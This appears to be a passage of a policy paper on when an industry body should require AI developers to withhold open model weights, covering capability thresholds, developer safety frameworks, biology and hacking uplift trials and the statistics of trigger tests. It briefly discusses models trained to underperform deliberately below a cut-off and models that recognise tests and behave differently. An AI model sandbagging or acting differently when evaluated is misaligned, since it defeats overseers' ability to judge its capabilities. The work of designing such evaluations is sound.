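Even the 3-month procedure would finish too late if the lag were only 64 days, as it was for Kimi K3.1 Pro. NERC's posting periods alone would take 145 days. An AI body would have the advantage over NERC that its rule could take effect as soon as the supervisor approved it, because developers need no new equipment to withhold weights.

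Hassabis's plan for developers to share models up to 30 days before release would add at most a month of warning. That raises the limit to between 5 and 8 months, which is still too short for a 12-month procedure. Members could give more notice by reporting results from models still in development. Raschka's dates are for public models, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. An industry body is well placed to collect such reports, though a member that wanted to delay a rule would have a reason to test its models late.

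An industry body that waited for an open developer's announcement before writing a rule would not finish in time. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It gave about 12 days' notice for K3.1 Pro (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). Notice this short allows only a quick test, such as the one in which the two institutes found K3 well below the latest closed models at hacking.

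The body may also have no authority over the first open developer to cross a threshold. By Raschka's figures, the best Chinese open model is about three months ahead of the best American one. A five-month procedure could therefore finish in time to bind Amazon but too late to keep the capability from becoming public.

Events since April 2026 offer a partial check on the arithmetic. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen that month. A 12-month procedure begun then would end in April 2027, while a lag of 4 to 7 months would put a comparable open model between August and November 2026. On 23 October, the best open model on Epoch's cyber index still scored below both. So the lag for this jump was at least six months, towards the long end of AISI's range, though AISI had warned that its figures could not predict how soon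 open models would match it. The 12-month procedure would finish before open models caught up only if the lag reached a full year.

### Thresholds that describe a harm

Thomas calls the mismatch between AI and law the "pacing problem" and says that a framework calibrated for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4. This problem affects lists of tests and cut-off scores, and any definition that depends on being near the frontier, but it affects a threshold that describes a harm much less. "Expert-level help in making a pathogen" means the same thing whether the best model scores 150 or 180, although more models will cross that threshold as they improve.

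This considerably weakens the case against slow procedures. A body could spend two years agreeing on which harms justify withholding weights, provided it started long before any model came close to enabling them. W would then be large enough to satisfy the condition for almost any P. Once in force, the rule would apply to every later model without another vote, so the body would have to act before the first open release only once for each harm.

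But a developer can't comply with a description alone. Somebody has to decide which test results count as expert-level help, and tests become less informative as models improve. Tests are also hard to settle years ahead, because drafters can't easily check whether a test separates dangerous models from harmless ones until some models are near the threshold. The body can therefore finish the description early, but not the tests that determine whether a given model may be published.

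A body also cannot use a model's distance from the frontier as a substitute for testing the harm. In an Epoch experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It studied security fixes that the developers had published but users had not yet received, and made web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. The same approach failed against Chrome. GLM-5.3 was 11 points behind the best closed models on the cyber index, yet anyone could download it and attempt this. If a body had set its cyber threshold at the level of the newest closed models, the threshold would not have covered GLM-5.3, even though the model could attack a browser with more than 200 million users.

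### Starting on a forecast

A body that needs 12 months and expects a lag of 4 to 7 months has to start 5 to 8 months before the first closed model crosses the threshold. It therefore has to predict the crossing, and recent predictions have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have strong records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

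Some forecasts were far too low. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 models would succeed four times out of five at tasks that take a person three hours. Models did so in April. If a body had relied on that forecast, it might have timed a 12-month procedure to finish in December. Given Mozilla's 4.4-month lag for open models, they would have reached that level around September, and the rule would have been about four months late.

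Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He was unsure in early 2025 whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly scores climb once they leave the bottom of a scale, where going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. His forecasts improved after he corrected both, so the bias may not be permanent. Most of his examples concern mathematics, coding and revenue, so forecasts of biological or hacking ability could err differently.

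A body could avoid forecasting dates by starting work when a model reaches some measured level below the threshold. On the ECI, starting when a model is 8 points short should leave nearly seven months at the usual pace. Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, scored 166, and Fable 5.2 scored 174 ten weeks later. With a threshold of 174, a body using this method would have had less than half the time it expected. If its procedure took 12 months, it would have needed a lag of nearly ten months to make up the difference.

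The body therefore has to set the warning level low enough to allow for jumps in capability, so it will sometimes draft a rule long before anyone needs it. Drafting early takes a few thousand hours of experts' time and may produce a test that has to be replaced before it is ever used, but if the body starts too late, the weights will already be public when the rule is ready.

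## What a written threshold has to specify

An industry body needs seven clauses to turn a phrase like "expert-level help in making a pathogen" into a rule developers can follow. These specify the harm to prevent, the actor who might cause it, the model ability that would help that actor, the baseline for measuring the help, the models covered, the duty that follows and when that duty begins. AI developers have drafted most of these clauses in their own safety frameworks, but mainly for models they host themselves. The body would therefore need to review every clause for a rule about withholding weights.

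### One developer's thresholds in detail

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to use them. This wording specifies an actor, an ability and a harm but no baseline, so a reader has to guess whether "significantly" means compared with a textbook, a search engine or last year's chatbot.

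The higher threshold, for novel weapons, is much more exact. The actor is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A system crosses the threshold if it lets the team do work that, with only the best AI models of 2023, would require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The harm is an event at least comparable to COVID-19.

Neither threshold mentions publishing weights. Anthropic recommends that a developer above either one make a strong argument that its products, or the theft of its weights, will not make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A developer about to publish its weights could hardly make that argument, since attackers could simply download them. But an industry body should state explicitly that members above either threshold must withhold their weights, because a member that wants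 to publish will look for another way to interpret the rule.

### How open weights change the clauses

The ability clause is the part of a threshold that differs most between hosted models and published weights. A developer that hosts a model can reasonably ask how dangerous it is with its refusals and filters switched on. But users may be able to strip those safeguards from published weights, as Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges, so the relevant ability for a weights threshold is what the model can do without them.

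People can also make a model more capable. Google tries to test models with the tools and extra run-time computing power that users are likely to combine with them, and it can retest a hosted model when better tools appear. For public weights, a later test would come too late, so the clause should cover the tools and further training that an attacker could plausibly obtain over a stated period, perhaps two years. Nobody can test with tools that don't exist yet, so in practice the clause would need an allowance based on how much earlier models improved after release.

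A company that hosts a model has some control over who uses it, because it can verify identities, watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this and will not see the misuse. Google recommends only moderately strong security for a model that crosses its biological threshold, partly because the poorly and moderately resourced attackers who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it. That reasoning doesn't apply to published weights, which those attackers can download.

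The harm specified in a threshold can determine how long the duty to withhold weights lasts. Google points out that automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage from a stolen hacking model, while defences against some chemical and biological threats are difficult to build. An industry body could therefore let the duty to withhold a hacking model end when software makers have fixed the kinds of flaw it can find, while a duty based on help with pathogens might have no end date.

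A written threshold has to specify the baseline for comparison, because a badly chosen one can make the rule ineffective. Suppose a body compares each new model with the best open model already available, and allows publication if the new one raises an attacker's chance of success by no more than a quarter. If that chance starts at 1%, eight successive releases can each pass and together raise it to about 6%. With a fixed baseline and a limit of twice the original chance, the fourth of those releases would fail.

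A fixed baseline also has a drawback. If a foreign developer outside the body's reach publishes a model above the threshold, members still may not publish an equally capable one, although withholding it would protect hardly anyone. Google defines its capability levels against a world without generative AI, but considers what other public models can already do when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An industry body could likewise keep its threshold fixed but grant an exemption if a member successfully argues that an equally capable model is already public.

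The clause on which models are covered has to deal with modified versions. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, explains that Google counts checkpoints and versions as one model if their base capabilities come from the same foundational training run. Google looks for material increases in capability to decide whether a later version needs another full assessment. That works inside one company, but with open weights, a second company can take a harmless published model, train it further on virology data and publish the result without having done a foundational training run. A rule that covered only original developers would not apply to the modified model.

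The duty to withhold weights needs a definition of publishing, because a developer that stores weights on a cloud provider's machines, or lends them to a testing laboratory under contract, has shared them without publishing them. The body also has to decide whether to restrict only the weights or the model itself. Google did the latter on 30 September, when it withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being and limited who could use it, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. A duty to withhold weights is less restrictive, since the developer could still sell the model to everyone as a hosted service. It also does not address the risks of developing and testing models internally, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described as growing.

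A written threshold has to specify when the duty to withhold weights begins. If it began only when a test proved a model dangerous, a developer could publish while the evidence was still unclear. OpenAI's handling of Astra, then an unreleased model, suggests that the duty should begin when the developer cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top hacking level in its framework. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from a few days of test results and expert opinion, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

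Requiring developers to withhold weights whenever they can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold seems right, because publication can't be reversed, but the rule will block more harmless models as the whole field improves. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was getting harder to rule out confidently that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. A company that builds its business on open weights could face the same difficulty with every release.

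### Where the developers' thresholds differ

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical, which carry different duties. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and a Critical model also needs safeguards during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary that includes the High thresholds, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment, and its main concern is the cyber threshold. Google's framework dates from April 2026, and Rijo found in late September that it was still the newest edition.

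| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help with biological or chemical weapons | People with basic technical training; separately, well-resourced teams | Actors with low to medium resources | Novices (High) |
| Harm | Catastrophic damage; for novel weapons, comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Creation of a known threat, with no minimum number of deaths |
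| Baseline | Best AI models of 2023, for novel weapons only | No generative AI | Tools available in 2021 |
| Cyber threshold | No separate one | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | High: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws. Critical: does so without human help against many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal |
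| What follows | A strong argument that catastrophe does not become significantly more likely (a recommendation to the industry) | Mitigation until the risk is acceptable, with an exception for open release | No deployment until risks are sufficiently minimized |

A model that lets a novice make a known chemical weapon capable of killing a few dozen people would cross OpenAI's High threshold, which requires only that the novice can create the threat. It would probably not cross Anthropic's lower threshold, because most people would not call a few dozen deaths catastrophic, terrible as they are. At Google it would probably reach only a "tracked" level, an earlier warning tier with lighter measures for attacks that could cause "significant but not severe" harm. The three companies could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model had crossed a threshold.

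The gap is wider for hacking. A model that cheaply builds working attacks on a popular browser might well reach OpenAI's High level. It would not reach Critical unless it could do the same to many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks by itself. Whether it reached Google's threshold would depend on an estimate of the damage. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, so its current thresholds would not require the company to repeat its limited release of April on cyber grounds alone.

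OpenAI's and Google's cyber thresholds also measure different things. OpenAI's Critical threshold describes what a model can do by itself, so testers can give it a task and watch. Google's depends on added expected harm, which testers can estimate only by assuming how many attackers there are, whom they would target and how quickly defenders would respond. A body that wants a verdict within days should probably define the ability as OpenAI does, and use an estimate like Google's to decide how much ability is too much. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses broader language than the Critical threshold. It describes cyber risk as including models that significantly lower the barriers to entry for malicious actors, which a model could do without being able to attack anything unaided.

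Meta, for years the best-known American publisher of open weights, used another comparison in its February 2025 framework. The test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On that wording, a model that merely matched something already available would presumably pass, so the baseline would again move as more capable tools became available.

Of the three frameworks in the table, only Google's mentions deliberately publishing weights, and only as an exception. Google may accept less security than it recommends if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks", but it doesn't explain how it would weigh them. A company can leave that judgment to its own managers, but if an industry body copied the clause, any member could exempt itself from the threshold.

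The Frontier Model Forum, the industry group Thomas wanted to turn into the SRO, is the obvious place to reconcile these definitions. It has published technical reports on frontier safety frameworks, which Google lists among the work that informed its own framework. OpenAI consulted the Forum, among others, when it chose its risk categories, and the FARO that Google proposes could borrow the Forum's guidelines. The companies now work with much the same categories: chemical and biological weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. They have not settled on the same actor, baseline or level of harm. An AI body would start from a shared list of dangers but would still have to draft nearly every clause of the threshold itself.

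### Compute as a stand-in for ability

A threshold based on the amount of arithmetic used in training avoids these arguments about actors and baselines. A developer knows the amount before training finishes, and an auditor can check it against the records. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for every parameter and every token (a word or part of a word). A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would need about 1.02 × 10^26 operations (6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13), just over the 10^26 in the 2026 proposals.

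The figure became popular because it singles out a few large companies. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation) notes that only the largest training runs reach it, and would apply the rules only to developers that had also spent $100 million on training in the past year. This is a defensible way to decide whom to regulate, though whoever sets the figure can change which companies the rules cover.

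A training-compute limit of 10^26 operations would work badly as a threshold for withholding weights. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A very capable model that uses 50 billion at a time could be trained on 30 trillion tokens with only 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the limit. Training methods also improve. If they became three times as efficient each year, a rate Anthropic uses as an example in its policy, an ability that took 10^26 operations would take about 10^25 two years later. ARI expects such improvements and would have the regulator review the number on a fixed cycle. The count also leaves out run-time computing and tools, which can make a published model much more capable. The limit would also catch harmless models, since a video generator could exceed it and still be of no use to a bioweapons team.

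This is why Google wants to replace the figure with a test of capability. The number of operations measures the developer's effort, but the danger depends on what the resulting model can do. ARI would also move to a definition based on capability, with technical help from CAISI. Compute could still be useful as an easily measured signal that a model needs testing. But a body that tested only models above 10^26 operations would miss small, efficient or specially trained ones, so it would need other signals too. Google considers a model's size, origin and scores on general benchmarks when it decides whether a new version needs a full assessment.

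### Broad wording and exact wording

A capability threshold can use broad wording, such as "significantly help", or it can be a score on a named test. Broad wording lasts longer but leaves room for argument. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment looks like, and thinks outside parties should ultimately decide whose argument is adequate. An industry body could do this, but it would be deciding case by case, so a developer could spend a year and a large sum training a model without knowing whether it would be allowed to publish it.

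Exact wording lets a developer tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, but it goes out of date quickly. Anthropic once specified its tests in advance and stopped in 2024, for reasons that also apply to an industry body. Fixed tests may miss new risks or be stricter than the danger justifies. The most accurate tests also changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve each one in advance. A vote among a dozen competitors is unlikely to be faster than approval by one company's board.

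ARI proposes that each developer express its thresholds as model behaviour or test results. This is a reasonable compromise if the rule specifies the behaviour and a separate technical annex specifies the test results. For example, the rule could be that a model must not help a novice team release a pathogen, and the annex could list this year's tests for whether it does.

Some exact details keep their meaning over time, such as a baseline of "the best AI models of 2023". But that baseline becomes harder to reproduce, because by 2030 it may be difficult to recruit science graduates who have never worked with anything better. Google's baseline of no generative AI would have the same problem. A body could avoid this by running the comparison group early and keeping the results, which is another reason to start before any model is near the threshold.

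### What can be public

A published biological test could show an attacker which steps in making a pathogen are hardest and what a correct solution looks like. Publication can also spoil the test, because later models may train on the questions and memorize the answers.

Most of the rule can nevertheless be public. Publishing the kind of harm, the assumed actor, the baseline and the duty reveals nothing useful, and companies need to see the duty to comply with it. Much of the method can also be public, including how many people took part in a trial, how testers removed the safeguards and who checked the results. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on threat modelling, eliciting the model's full ability and independent outside tests. The test questions, laboratory protocols and particular organisms should stay confidential.

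Whether to publish the cut-off score is harder to decide. Developers need it to plan, and an attacker learns almost nothing from the score alone. But a developer that knows the score can aim just below it by training the model to do badly on that kind of question while retaining the underlying ability. Keeping the questions secret makes this more difficult, and testers can look for deliberate underperformance, as Google does in its Argon report. It is probably better to publish the score as long as the questions stay secret.

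Someone outside the body still has to check the secret part, or a university that objects to a threshold will be arguing against evidence it can't see. Anthropic has a partial solution for its risk reports, the latest of which is *Risk Report* (2026), from August. When Anthropic removes something from the public version, it says so and tries to give a reason. When it uses outside reviewers, they see nearly everything, and Anthropic asks them to publish their views on whether the reasoning holds up and whether the removals were justified. It also asks them whether anything missing from the public version matters to their disagreements with the company. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

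But Anthropic requires such a review only in limited circumstances, mainly when a report has significant redactions and covers a model that can automate AI research. An industry body should have every confidential annex reviewed, and people who use open weights should choose some of the reviewers. Google's proposal would help a little, since staff of its FARO could hold security clearances. But they would work for the body, and the university would want a reviewer who doesn't.

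### An illustrative threshold

A biological threshold along these lines might read as follows. The rule, which would be entirely public:

1. This rule aims to prevent a biological attack that could kill thousands of people.
2. It assumes an attack by a small team with undergraduate training in biology, a modest budget and no specialist.
3. A model crosses the threshold if, with its safeguards removed, it would at least double the team's chance of carrying out such an attack. The assessment includes tools and further training that the team could obtain within two years of publication.
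4. The comparison is with the same team using the internet and published literature but no generative AI.
5. The rule covers every model that a member trains or modifies, whatever its size and whoever made the original.
6. A member may not publish the weights of a model above the threshold, or give them to anyone who has not agreed by contract to protect them. Other rules govern hosted access.
7. The duty begins when the member cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. It ends when the body confirms that the model is below it, or grants an exemption because equally capable weights are already public.

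The technical annex, which would be partly confidential:

- The tests, including written problems, laboratory planning and supervised practical work with harmless organisms.
- The size and training of the groups that work with and without the model, and the amount that counts as a modest budget.
- The effort testers must put into removing safeguards and adding tools, and the allowance for later improvements.
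- The method for turning test results into an estimate of the team's overall chance of success.
- The cut-off score, and a lower score at which a member can no longer rule out a crossing.
- In a confidential part, the questions, organisms, protocols and correct answers.

METR's *Pre Frontier Safety Framework* suggests thousands of deaths as one possible definition of catastrophe and billions of dollars of damage as another. The threshold's other terms are open to argument. Two years may be too short for a file that will circulate indefinitely, and a body might prefer to protect against better-funded teams. The exemption in the last clause could also tempt a member to wait for a foreign rival to publish first.

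The hardest part to test is "at least double". Nobody can ethically run the whole attack, so testers have to measure each step separately and combine the results. Suppose a team attempts an attack with five steps and has an independent 40% chance of success at each. Its overall chance is about 1%. If a model raises the chance at each step to 46%, the overall chance doubles to about 2%, and the developer must withhold the weights. A trial with a few dozen volunteers could easily miss a difference of six percentage points.

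## How a test result becomes a binding trigger

A trigger evaluation is a test used to decide whether a model counts as having crossed a capability threshold. Nobody can directly measure whether a model doubles a small team's chance of a successful attack, so testers use scores as a proxy for the danger. They choose the tests, draw out the model's full ability, score the results and compare them with a cut-off. If the result is close, they test again. Someone must then decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, and the developer may challenge that decision.

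The AI company Reflection made this kind of judgment in November 2026 for the open-weight release of its model Beam. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company compared Beam with 12 other open models on written biology questions and DNA-design tasks, and ran a small trial with human volunteers. It rated Beam "Limited" in all four of its risk categories, meaning that the model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. That baseline rises with every open release. Reflection weighed the test results together with the practical barriers to misuse and the availability of similar models elsewhere, so no single score determined the rating. The company chose the tests, ran most of them and judged the results. An industry body would have to take over at least some of that work.

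### How well tests predict harm

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). The best evidence so far suggests that such a score doesn't mean a model can turn a novice into a competent virologist, so an industry body probably can't just set its threshold at the expert score.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading AI models of the time, without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone on tasks that together model the production of a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The AI group did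 better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but none of the differences was statistically significant.

Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial is weak evidence that AI doesn't help. Its designers had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it would be without AI, or multiplying it by 2.6. If a developer had to withhold model weights until it could rule out a doubling, a trial like this would not allow it to publish them.

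Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.42, though the range again included no benefit. They call this gain modest, but the same gain at every step of the five-step attack described earlier would raise the team's overall chance of success from 1% to about 6%.

AI made a much larger difference in tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of questions and design problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The sample was small, however. Ten people without a technical background answered the written questions, and 47 with a technical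 background did the coding tasks, usually one each.

The two trials' results are consistent if AI is better at supplying knowledge than at teaching manual skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this evidence, also suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. It adds that people with some university biology may gain more than novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A body that assumes trained attackers in its rule should recruit trained volunteers for its tests.

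Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested planning in a larger study from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They asked 527 non-experts to write attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. Some had a model, some had only a search engine, and a third group wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI. Only the radiological plans met the researchers' predefined standard for material uplift, and the biological plans showed the least uplift. Nobody carried out a plan, so the grades are the experts' estimates of what would have worked.

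A high score on a biology quiz is a reason to examine a model more closely, but it is weak evidence that the model is dangerous. A low score is more informative, if the testers tried hard to get correct answers, because a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to be able to teach the subject.

Hacking tests can resemble the real harm much more closely, because testers can let a model attack a copy of a real target. AISI's simulated company network and Epoch's experiment with Firefox both work this way. Testers can estimate how much skilled labour a model could replace by comparing its progress with the time an expert would need, though a simulated company may be easier to attack than one with alert staff. Reflection used 50 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Software checks the text, so the score doesn't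 depend on graders' judgement. But only 10 of the 50 challenges test long operations, so one lucky success raises that part of the score by 10 percentage points.

### When a test stops discriminating

Leading models score above 90% on popular older benchmarks, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). A trigger can stop being useful well before its test is this saturated, once every model exceeds the threshold.

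In Reflection's results, all 13 models beat the experts' 31% on a 100-question test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, scoring between 48.3% and 61%. A threshold set at the expert score would have applied to all of them, including models that anyone can already download. Beam came first, but the top five were within one percentage point of each other, a far smaller gap than chance could produce on 100 questions. On a general molecular biology test, Beam came eighth, with 48.5%.

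*SPRING-5* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, proposes three inexpensive checks that would suit almost any test:

- **The highest attainable score.** If 6 answers in a 100-question key are wrong, a perfect model gets 94, and a model on 93 has almost nothing left to show.
- **The smallest difference that exceeds noise.** Two models closer together than this have tied, whatever the ranking.
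- **The groups of tasks that no longer separate the entrants.** An overall score can keep rising on a few hard tasks after most of the test has stopped being useful.

A trigger also has to separate harmless models from dangerous ones. The body could keep an old model that is considered harmless and run it on each version of the test. If the old model scores about as high as a new one that has helped volunteers in a trial, the test no longer tracks the danger. The body should also write some new questions for each version. A model that does much better on the old questions than on new ones of similar difficulty has probably memorized answers, and the body should start replacing the test.

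### Elicitation and scoring

Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability, with better prompts, tools or further training. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do applies only to one testing setup unless it describes this effort. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices using them, so the novices were not drawing out the models' full ability. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. In both studies, a more practised attacker might have gained more from the models.

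Further training matters most for open weights. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that such training substantially raised open models' scores on hazardous chemistry tasks. Refusals can also hide ability that an attacker would recover by removing them. Beam refused 4.9% of the questions on an advanced biology test, and excluding them raised its accuracy only from 37.9% to 39.8%. But it refused 64.6% of the openly high-risk requests in another test, and a low score on questions like those would reveal little about what the model could do without the refusals. Testers should train the refusals away before measuring a model against a weights threshold.

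Elicitation has no natural end, and a developer that wants to publish the weights has an incentive to stop early. The technical annex could set a minimum amount of work and then require testers to continue until another week raises the score by less than, say, two points. Models can also recognise many tests as tests and may behave differently in them.

Small scoring decisions can also move a result across the threshold. In one DNA-design task, Beam succeeded in 23 of 28 completed attempts, or 82%. Reflection left out two more attempts that ran out of time, and counting them as failures would have lowered the score to 77%. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of ordinary digital work, a task passes with an overall score of at least 85% and no component below 3 out of 5. Raising that minimum to 4 cut the share of runs that passed from 31.7% to 28.8% and left the ranking of the models almost unchanged.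 A buyer comparing models could ignore the difference, but a weights rule depends on a model's score, not its rank, so the annex has to fix these details before anyone sees a result.

The annex also has to specify whether the model's best or usual attempt counts. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between the two with 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and 100% on a best-of-four measure, but averaged 85.8% when they had to get every variant right on every try. The gap can be much wider on hard tasks. On a test of whether an agent could get DNA orders past safety screening, Beam averaged 27.9%, but 51.6% when only the best of three attempts counted.

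The right measure depends on how much a failed attempt sets the attacker back. A hacker can run a model repeatedly and see at once when an attempt succeeds. At a 20% chance per attempt, ten independent attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success, so a hacking trigger should depend on whether any of many attempts succeeds. Consistency matters more in a laboratory, where a wrong instruction can waste weeks and a novice may not notice the error. Even there, a body should be wary of clearing a model just because it is inconsistent, since a patient team could ask the same question several times and compare the answers.

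### Measurement error and the action line

Suppose the annex contains 200 tasks, and a model crosses the threshold if it would succeed at 50% or more of all tasks of that kind. The 200 tasks are a sample, so the model's score on them will differ somewhat from its true success rate. The typical size of the difference, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true success rate and n is the number of tasks.

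For a model whose true rate is 53%, the standard error is √(0.53 × 0.47/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 50% threshold is three points, or 0.85 standard errors, below that rate. If the body withheld weights only at a measured score of 50% or higher, then under the normal approximation it would fail to withhold this model's weights about 20% of the time, even though the model's true rate is over the threshold. For a model with a true rate of exactly 50%, it would fail to do so half the time.

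The body can reduce the risk by acting at a lower score. To miss a model whose true score is exactly 50% only one time in twenty, it has to set the action line at 44.2%, which is 1.645 standard errors (5.8 points) below 50%. The table gives the chance that each model triggers the duty.

| True success rate | Over the threshold? | Action line at 50% | Action line at 44.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | No | Under 1% | 11% |
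| 44% | No | 4% | 48% |
| 47% | No | 20% | 79% |
| 50% | Yes | 50% | 95% |
| 53% | Yes | 80% | 99% |

The lower line would stop more harmless models, as the first three rows show. If nine harmless models arrived in a year, three at each of those rates, the 50% line would stop fewer than one on average, and the 44.2% line about four. Their developers would have done nothing wrong, and researchers would lose models that were safe to publish. The lower line still seems right as a first step, because failing to stop a dangerous model is the only one of the two errors that can't be reversed.

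This calculation assumes the tasks are independent. If they came in groups of four close variants, with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same group, 200 tasks would provide only as much information as 80 independent ones, and the line would have to drop to about 41%. Running every question three times, as Reflection did, averages out the model's inconsistency but does not add new questions. The calculation also leaves out poor elicitation, which can shift a score by far more than six points, and it can't show that 50% was the right cut-off.

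### The second round

Using more tasks narrows the margin. With 800 fresh tasks, the standard error halves and the action line rises to 47.1%. A harmless model at 44% would have about a 4% chance of triggering in the second round, down from 48% in the first. A model at 47% would still have almost an even chance of triggering, so the body cannot avoid withholding weights from some developers just below the threshold.

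A second round of testing raises the chance of missing a model that has reached the threshold. A model at exactly 50% has a 5% chance of passing the first round and, if it fails, a 5% chance of passing the second, which adds up to almost 10%. To keep the total near 5%, the body would have to make both rounds stricter, with passing lines at about 43.1% and 46.5%.

For biology, the second round should include a trial with human participants as well as more questions. A good trial is slow. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks in the laboratory, and Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to recruit 527 participants. The threshold is already in force, so the weights stay withheld during the trial, but the developer has to wait.

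A small, short trial may be inconclusive. In Reflection's trial, ten people used Beam and ten used Kimi K3 for five hours each to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. The company concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices, but with ten people per group, the trial could easily have missed a model that helps one novice in twenty. It also had no group without AI, so it could show only whether Beam helped users more than a model that was already available.

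The body could reserve the heaviest testing for new kinds of models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit for open releases that exceed the closed frontier. It also recommends retesting after any material change to a model. A developer whose model fails might want to change it and test again. After the radiological finding, Amazon added protective training, updated its content moderation, and found that the model no longer exceeded the criteria. Neither measure would reliably protect published weights, so a retest for open weights would have to leave out the moderation system and try to undo the training.

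### A score, a set of tests or a panel

A single-score trigger is the quickest to apply, and a developer can predict its result. Thomas's hypothetical begins with such a trigger, a biological benchmark that sets off further tests. A single-score trigger is also the easiest to game, and the whole rule fails when its one test stops being a useful measure.

A body that uses several tests needs a rule for combining their results. Three independent tests might each catch a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly flag a harmless one 5% of the time. If one positive result is enough, the body catches 99% of dangerous models and flags 14% of harmless ones. If at least two must be positive, it catches 90% and flags under 1%. If all three must be positive, it catches only 51%. Real tests overlap, so the gains from combining them would be smaller. For example, two multiple-choice biology exams from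 the same publisher provide much less information than two independent tests.

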